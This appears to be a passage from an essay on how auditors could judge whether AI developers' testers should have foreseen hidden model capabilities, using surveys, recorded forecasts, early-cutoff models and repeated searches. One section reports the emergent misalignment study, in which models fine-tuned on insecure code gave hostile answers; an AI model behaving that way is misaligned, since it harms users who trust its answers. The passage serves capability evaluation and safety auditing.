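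Others reply that companies move on to the next model before they have finished exploring the current one. When skeptics ask for an example of something a current model could do with better elicitation, they answer that nobody should expect to have one, because nobody could have listed in 2020 what people would later get GPT-3 to do.

This reply is right that failing to name a missing technique is weak evidence that none exists, just as the team with 500 ideas can't name the winners it hasn't tried. But it doesn't show that the missing gains are still as large as they were in 2020. The measurements support the first group's view on short questions with clear answers, where developers have trained their models hardest. They give it less support on agents, since the choice of scaffold could still change a recent model's accuracy by 28 points in Starace's comparison.

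The measurements are also limited in an important way because Preet and colleagues tested techniques that were already known, which developers have had years to build into their models. Asking a model to reason predictably adds little when the model has learned to reason anyway. A safety argument has to allow for techniques that nobody has thought of yet, and tests of known techniques give only weak evidence of how much new ones will add.

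### What margin a developer could have left

Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer", which means introducing protective measures before a model reaches the level that seems dangerous. A developer can use their figures to set the buffer's size, by estimating how the model would perform with 5 or 20 times as much training compute and treating that as the performance users might later get from the model.

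Suppose a model passes 10% of a set of safe stand-in tasks, the developer considers 40% dangerous, and earlier models show that every tenfold increase in compute adds 15 points. The predicted scores are:

| Allowance for later gains | Predicted score |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| 5 times the compute | About 20% |
| 20 times the compute | About 30% |
| 2,000 times the compute | About 60% |

The inability argument holds for the ordinary gains in the survey but not for the largest ones. On the 2023 evidence, an allowance of 20 times is therefore a reasonable minimum, but it may not be enough. Large gains tend to be specific to one kind of task, so a developer worried about a particular skill should also fine-tune the model for that skill and test the result. The prediction also assumes that scores rise steadily with compute, which isn't always true. Step-by-step prompting, for example, helped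 large models a great deal but barely helped small ones. Gains from different methods can also add up, and Davidson and colleagues could not say how much several methods would achieve together.

Nobody had these figures in June 2020, so it would be unfair to blame OpenAI for not using an allowance of 20. But the GPT-3 paper had already shown that a few examples in the prompt could raise a score, and nobody had yet tried fine-tuning. That was enough to predict that users would get better results than the published scores. Even if OpenAI's testers had a good excuse for not thinking of the right prompt, they would have had none for a safety argument that depended on nobody else thinking of it.

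## Asking judges who do not know the answer

Counting the available ideas shows how likely testers were to try step-by-step prompting if they chose at random. Real testers start with whatever looks most promising, so an auditor also needs to know how promising the idea looked in June 2020. To keep hindsight out of that judgment, the auditor can ask someone who doesn't know that the idea worked. Researchers can survey their colleagues before publishing a result, or collect forecasts before anyone has the result. Years later, an auditor can still ask a language model whose training data end before the discovery, or give the old model to testers who have never heard of step-by-step prompting.

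These methods hide different amounts. Someone who rates the idea of adding worked steps to a prompt has already received the idea and lacks only the outcome, while someone who searches from scratch has to think of it first. Finding a technique takes at least three things:

Chance of finding it = chance of thinking of it × chance of then trying it × chance of then noticing that it works

Suppose a team has a 30% chance of thinking of worked steps, a 90% chance of trying them if it does, and an 80% chance of then noticing the benefit. Its overall chance of finding the capability is about 22%. A survey could correctly find that nearly everyone considers the idea worth trying, but the auditor would still not know how likely the team was to think of it.

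### Surveys before publication

In 1949 the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld reviewed a huge study of American soldiers in the Second World War. He listed some findings with a short explanation of each, for instance that southerners coped better with the heat of the South Sea islands because they were used to it. Then he revealed that the researchers had found the opposite. Behavioral Scientist's *Solving the Problem of “Obviousness” with Prediction Platforms* retells the story as an early demonstration of hindsight bias. It works because readers can't tell a real finding from an invented one when both sound reasonable, and a survey can turn that into a measurement:

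1. Before publishing, the researchers describe each real result in a sentence or two.
2. They write invented results in the same style, about experiments that somebody could plausibly have run.
3. They shuffle the list and ask people who haven't heard of the work how surprising each result would be.
4. They compare the ratings of the real results with those of the invented ones.

The list includes invented results because a surprise rating is hard to interpret on its own. An average of 7 out of 10 could come from respondents who find everything surprising, but not if the same people gave the invented results a 4. Even so, a real result that is no more surprising than the others in a list of 20 will rank first by chance about one time in 20.

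Betley and colleagues used this method in their 2025 paper *Emergent Misalignment*. They had fine-tuned language models to write insecure code, and the models then gave harmful or hostile answers to open-ended questions on unrelated subjects, such as power or society. The models could still refuse direct requests for harmful help. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) explains that this distinguishes the effect from an ordinary jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets around a model's safety training.

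Before releasing their paper, Betley and colleagues mixed their real results with invented ones and asked researchers how surprising each was, and the researchers found the real results surprising. This fits with the team having found the effect by accident, as *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports.

Intelligibberish's *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026) also reports that experts failed to predict the result, but it places the survey before the experiments, which can't be right because the survey contained the real results. The order matters because researchers who already have a surprising result can make it stand out by writing dull alternatives, or look tame by writing absurd ones. Someone who doesn't know the real result should therefore write the alternatives.

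The description of the real result can also mislead respondents if it is too general. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the effect depended heavily on seemingly minor properties of the training data. In one test, a few examples of good behavior appeared to correct a model's behavior almost immediately, but this was largely because the two sets of examples differed in length. A respondent who thought the original effect unlikely may therefore have been right about many similar experiments. A survey should specify the model and the training data precisely enough that all respondents rate the same result.

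For an audit of testers, the main weakness of a survey is that it gives respondents an idea the testers would have had to think of themselves. An engineer in June 2020 might have said that worked steps would obviously help GPT-3 without ever having thought of writing any. Low surprise among respondents is therefore much weaker evidence against the testers than high surprise is in their favor. High surprise is fairly good evidence because it suggests the testers had little reason to try the idea.

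A survey also has to happen before the result becomes public. No known survey covered step-by-step prompting in 2020, and it is too late to run one now because almost anyone who could give an informed opinion has seen a chatbot write out its steps.

### Forecasts recorded in advance

The economists Stefano DellaVigna, Devin Pope and Eva Vivalt proposed a more systematic version in *Predict science to improve science* (2019), in which researchers would routinely collect predictions to guard against hindsight bias. On the website they launched, a research team posts a survey that takes 5 to 15 minutes, and forecasters predict the outcome without seeing each other's answers. The team then compares the predictions with the results.

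By 2024 the site had collected 53,298 forecasts on 100 projects. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analyzed them when 66 of the projects had results. Forecasters overestimated the effects on average, but their average forecast was still a good guide to which effects would be larger. Expertise in the field didn't improve accuracy, and more confident people tended to be less accurate. An auditor who wants to know what was foreseeable should therefore prefer the average of many recorded forecasts to the opinion of one confident specialist.

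The Forecasting Research Institute has the largest collection of such forecasts for AI. It surveys experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the forecasts from its 2022 tournament on four AI milestones. On average, superforecasters had given a probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts had given 24.6%. The table adds some of the institute's later questions.

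| Question | Forecast | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025? (asked in 2022) | 2.3% (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | It did, in July 2025 | Too low |
| Best score in 2026 on a set of hard programming problems (asked in late 2025) | 14% (median expert) | At least 33% | Too low |
| When will a model match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test? | After 2030 (median) | OpenAI's o3 matched one within months | Too late |
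| Share of novices who complete three laboratory tasks with the help of language models in mid-2025 | 27% (median) | 5.2% | Too high |
| The same, with only the internet | 12% (median) | 6.6% | Too high |

The programming result, from *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, depends on very few problems. A reader commented that GPT-5.2 had solved five of 15, and that earlier models together had already solved three. The virology forecast comes from *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, which surveyed 46 experts and 22 general forecasters. The laboratory forecasts come from *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues.

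The panels mostly underestimated how well models would do on written tests and overestimated how well people using models would do in a laboratory. But AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes a separate exercise for 2025 in which the combined forecast was about right on benchmarks and too low on AI companies' revenue. An auditor therefore can't correct every forecast by the same amount.

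It is also unclear whether to ask experts or superforecasters. Experts predicted the 2022 milestones more accurately, but in the laboratory trial the median virologist predicted that 40% of the novices with language models would succeed, while the median superforecaster predicted 16%. Recording the two groups' predictions separately at least prevents someone from later choosing the group that supports their verdict.

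A recorded forecast is valuable because nobody can revise it after learning the outcome. But someone has to think of the technique early enough to ask for a forecast about it. Asking "Will worked steps raise GPT-3's score?" would also have revealed the technique to any tester who read the question.

Asking how large the improvement would be avoids both problems. In June 2020, a panel could have estimated the best score anyone would get within a year on a set of 200 word problems by prompting GPT-3, without retraining it. If the median forecast had been double the published score, OpenAI's testers would have had warning that a better prompt probably existed, even though nobody on the panel could describe it.

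Existing panels rarely hold the model fixed in this way. For instance, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, also from the Forecasting Research Institute, asked for forecasts of the longest software task that models could complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The median expert said 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 at the time of the survey. Better models and better use of the same models would both count toward that figure, so it can't show how much improvement people expected from elicitation alone.

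### Models with an earlier cutoff

A language model whose training data end in 2019 has read nothing about GPT-3, so it could in principle judge step-by-step prompting without hindsight. An auditor would describe the idea alongside others from the same period, ask the model which would work best, and check whether the correct answer had leaked to the model.

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can predict which of two competing research ideas will do better. They took pairs of ideas from conference papers, such as two methods for jailbreaking a model, and recorded which had done better on most of the paper's tests. At least one idea in each of the 1,585 test pairs came out after June 1, 2024, which they give as GPT-4.1's cutoff. They showed the model each pair in both orders and counted a prediction as correct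 only if the model chose the better idea both times.

Without special training, GPT-4.1 scored 51.9%, about what guessing would give, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did little better. After fine-tuning on 6,000 older pairs, GPT-4.1 scored 77%. On 45 pairs about language models, a majority vote of five human specialists was right 48.9% of the time and the fine-tuned system 64.4%. The difference is only seven pairs, so it could partly be luck. But the specialists did about as well as guessing would, which is a reason to doubt that a dispute can be settled by asking a few experts whether an idea looked promising.

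The method is harder to use on old cases. When Wen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5, whose training data end in September 2021, its accuracy rose only from 45.0% to 53.7%. They suspect that GPT-4.1 did better because it reasons better and knows more recent research. Even GPT-3.5 may already know about a discovery made in July 2020, since its training data end more than a year later.

Smaller models might still be good enough. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models with 8 billion parameters beat much larger ones at a similar task. An auditor could try the same training on a model built with a strict cutoff. *DatedGPT* (2026) presents twelve such models, one for each year from 2013 to 2024, with 1.3 billion parameters each. For GPT-3's release, the auditor would use the 2019 model, because the 2020 model's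 training data could include the AI Dungeon players' posts. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) presents similar models that users can chat with, built mainly for financial forecasting. But the largest models in these yearly families have only 4 billion parameters, according to *A Language Model from 1913* (2026).

A model can also suggest ideas instead of judging them, which tests how likely someone was to think of a technique at all. The auditor first writes a rule for which suggestions count as the technique. The auditor then gives the model the problem and the weak scores, asks for 200 things to try, and has someone who doesn't know the discovery remove the duplicates. If worked steps appear in most of 50 such lists, they were probably easy to think of. If they never appear, that is weak evidence that they were hard to think of,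 because a small model may miss ideas that any engineer would have.

Language models may be particularly weak at judging how original an idea is. Lu, Luo and Yu (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?*, had GPT-4o review finance papers presented at conferences in 2024, after its training cutoff, and compared its scores with what three leading journals later published. Papers that it rated one standard deviation higher overall were 44% more likely to appear in those journals, an increase of 2.9 percentage points on a base rate of 6.5%. Its scores for correctness and clarity predicted publication, but its scores for originality and significance did not, and GPT-5 showed the same pattern. Journal decisions are an imperfect measure of originality, but an auditor will still get a more trustworthy answer by asking which of two ideas would raise a score than by asking how obvious an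 idea is.

### Foreknowledge leaks

A foreknowledge leak is information about the outcome that reaches a judge or a test that wasn't supposed to have it. Leaks are common when a model can search the web. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that has to predict, as if it were July 2024, whether Alphabet's share price will reach $190 by December. The model searches for "Google stock price analysis" and gets an article that mentions the December price. The search engine may be set to exclude later articles, but it often can't tell when a page was written or updated.

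Alur and colleagues estimate that about 1.65% of their search results contained a leak. They used a second language model to flag suspicious results and checked 502 results by hand. In that sample, the second model caught 16 of the 25 leaks and also flagged 65 harmless results. An unflagged result was very likely to be clean, but mainly because leaks were rare.

The leaks hardly mattered for their purpose. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Their system scored 0.1159 with every result included and 0.1161 without the flagged ones.

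An audit is much more vulnerable to leaks because it covers one discovery instead of hundreds of events. If leaks are independent, a judge who reads 10 search results has about a 15% chance of seeing at least one, and a judge who reads 50 has about a 56% chance. One article on the history of chain-of-thought prompting would be enough to spoil a verdict on GPT-3. The safest rule is to give the judge only a fixed folder of documents whose dates the auditor has checked, with no live search.

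Later text can also leak into training data. *A Language Model from 1913* reports that a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 produced the phrase "Digitized by Google" because the words were on the scanned pages. That phrase is harmless, but a modern editor's introduction to an old book could get in the same way. An ordinary model's real cutoff can also differ from its stated one. Training a model to chat can add newer knowledge too, so *DatedGPT* drew its chat examples from each model's own year.

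One simple check is to ask the model. Lu and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether each paper had been published, and for 90% of them it answered that it didn't know, even when given the authors' names. They dropped one paper because the model named the journal of an article that its authors had submitted before the cutoff. GPT-5 has a later cutoff, so they repeated the questions with it and dropped two more.

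To check whether a model knows about a later technique, an auditor can ask it for the best ways to improve GPT-3's arithmetic and when people discovered them. If the model gives the name the technique later received, or a date after the cutoff, it fails the check. Passing is weaker evidence, because a model may have learned from a discovery without being able to report it. For example, a model that has read thousands of worked solutions written by later chatbots could treat written steps as normal without knowing who first tried them. The auditor should ask this after collecting the model's judgments, since the question may suggest the answer.

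The best protection is to ask about things that haven't happened yet. Alur and colleagues also had their system forecast events that were still open. On the 64 that soon closed, it scored 0.1002 and betting market prices scored 0.1111, but there were too few events to distinguish the two statistically. *AI forecasting in 2026* warns that most claims that models forecast as well as the best humans rest on events that were already over, and that professional forecasters were still ahead in live contests as of May 2026. An auditor should similarly have more confidence in a model's opinion about a technique if the model has a record of judging techniques before anyone had tested them.

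### Repeating the search

The most direct way to learn whether a team would have found a capability is to give the old model to people who don't know about the capability and let them search. The auditor recruits teams that match the searcher described in the written standard, gives them the budget and documents available at the time, and counts how many find the capability.

The teams must not learn that there is something to find, because an engineer who hears that a model contains a famous hidden ability will search longer and more widely than an ordinary tester would. Each team should therefore get several models and tasks, some with no known trick, and the people supervising them should not know which is which. The auditor asks team members what they had already heard about each model only after the search, since asking beforehand would give hints.

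A quicker and more common test checks whether the old model succeeds with the right guidance. Success refutes the claim that the model lacked the ability, but it doesn't show that anyone would have found the ability before release. For example, typing "Let's think step by step" into a 2020 model today can't show that anyone would have typed it in 2020.

In 2026 some people claimed that small models could reproduce software vulnerabilities that Anthropic had reported for Claude Mythos Preview, one of its largest models. Whether such a demonstration is evidence that a small model could have found the vulnerability depends on what the model was given. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions (separate blocks of code) and one contains a flaw. A small model recognizes the flaw 80% of the time when shown that function, but also raises a false alarm on 5% of the functions without flaws. It looks nearly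 as good as the large model when it is shown only the flawed function. But if it searched the whole program, it would raise about 500 false alarms, which would take someone about three months to check at an hour each.

A fair test would give both models the whole program and the same budget, with no hint about the kind of flaw. It would also include programs with no known flaw and count false alarms. Showing a model only the suspicious file, or asking about the type of bug the larger model found, gives away part of the answer.

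The laboratory trial in the table of forecasts shows how large the difference between guided and unguided success can be, although it tested help for beginners, not the discovery of a technique. The nonprofit Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without language models for eight weeks. It gave them materials and very few instructions, and left them to get what help they could from the models. All three main tasks were completed by 5.2% of those with models and 6.6% of those without, a difference that could easily be chance. Yet *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a separate test in which o3 had matched a group of top virologists on written troubleshooting questions. The two tests measured different skills, and the novices used models from mid-2025, but anyone who had judged only by the written test would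 have expected far too much from the novices.

Repeating a search with ten teams of five engineers for a month takes 50 person-months of labor. If three of the ten teams find the technique, the best estimate of a team's chance is 30%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. If no team finds it, the chance could still be as high as about 25%. An experiment this small could show that a discovery was very easy or very hard, but if the chance was closer to 50%, it could not show whether it was above or below.

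AI agents could make the search cheaper, since an auditor can run hundreds of them. Each agent's training data must end before the discovery, which rules out today's capable agents for anything found in 2020. They suit recent discoveries much better. If someone publishes a new trick in October 2026, an agent whose training data end in early 2026 will not have seen it and may be capable enough to search for it.

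### Cost, leaks and old models

The methods also differ in whether an auditor can still use them years later.

| Method | Cost | Main leak | Does it need the old model? | Can it start after the discovery is famous? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey before publication | Low: a few hours for the researchers and minutes per respondent | The real result stands out, or respondents have heard rumors | No | No |
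| Recorded forecasts | Low to moderate: a standing panel needs staff and payments | The question names the technique | No, but someone must later test the model to score the forecast | No |
| Model with an early cutoff | Low if a suitable model exists, high if someone has to train one | Training data, search results or the prompt | No, but it needs a judge from before the discovery | Yes |
| Repeated search | High for human teams, moderate for agents | Testers know the trick or guess that one exists | Yes | Yes, if uninformed testers remain |

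The main obstacle is often access to the old model. OpenAI has withdrawn the older GPT-3 models, so an outsider can't repeat the 2020 search on the model the testers had. Models with public weights, such as GPT-2 and GPT-J, remain available to anyone who saved a copy. Similar models are an imperfect substitute, since step-by-step prompting helped some and made little difference to others. A developer could keep each released model, with its original settings, and give auditors access on request, even after ordinary users have stopped using it.

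For GPT-3, it is too late to run the survey or collect the forecasts that would have been most useful. The most practical choice is probably to have a small model with a 2019 cutoff suggest ideas, and to treat the result as weak evidence. This would cost little, and the auditor could compare the model's suggestions with the ideas people posted before June 2020.

### A list made before release

Developers can avoid this problem in future cases if, before releasing a model, they list every elicitation technique the testers thought of, including those they didn't try. These invented entries show what such a list might have looked like for GPT-3's arithmetic in June 2020.

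| Technique | Source of the idea | Estimated chance of doubling the score | What the testers did | Result or reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More solved examples in the prompt | Earlier tests of the same model | 20% | Tried for two days | Score rose from 20% to 23% |
| Commas in long numbers | A tester's suggestion | 10% | Tried for one hour | Helped with long sums, not with word problems |
| Worked steps in the solved examples | Ling's 2017 paper | 25% | Left out | Would take three days, and the team ran out of time |
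| Fine-tuning on worked solutions | The same paper | 50% | Left out | Needed thousands of new solutions |

The testers should record the estimates before trying anything, because after an attempt fails, people remember the idea as less promising than it seemed. They should also save the prompts and raw outputs, because a technique can work even when the recorded score is zero, as Nye and colleagues' scoring mistake showed. Someone who reads the outputs later may notice that the technique worked.

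The list's date has to be beyond dispute. A developer can calculate a hash of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character, and publish the code on the day of release. The list can stay private, which is sensible if it describes ways to get dangerous help from a model. An outside auditor should hold a copy so that the developer can't discard a list that turns out to be embarrassing.

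When someone later discovers a technique, the auditor checks whether it was on the testers' list. If the testers tried it, the auditor asks why they missed the benefit. If they listed it but didn't try it, the auditor can weigh the effort of trying it against their estimate of its chance of success and the harm they were trying to prevent. Saving three days would be a poor reason to skip a technique with a 25% chance of exposing a serious danger. If the technique isn't on the list, the testers probably didn't think of it, and the auditor has to decide whether a competent team would have.

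A developer could abuse the list by filling it with thousands of vague entries, so that every later discovery appears to have been considered. Requiring a specific description and an estimate for each entry makes this harder. Lawyers may instead press for fewer entries, since an idea that was listed but not tested could become evidence in court. Staff who fear blame will also stop recording their doubts. A regulator could reduce that fear by penalizing a missing or altered list more heavily than an honest entry that turned out to be wrong.

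The testers should also estimate the chance that an unlisted technique will push the model past the danger threshold within a year. If they estimate 5% for each of 20 releases, they should expect about one such surprise. Five surprises would show that their searches were much less thorough than they believed, whether or not anyone could have foreseen a particular one.

The entries can also improve later surveys. Before a researcher publishes a new technique, an auditor can mix it with ideas from the developer's list and ask people outside the company which they would try first. The testers wrote those ideas before anyone knew the answer, so nobody could have chosen them to make the discovery look obvious or strange.
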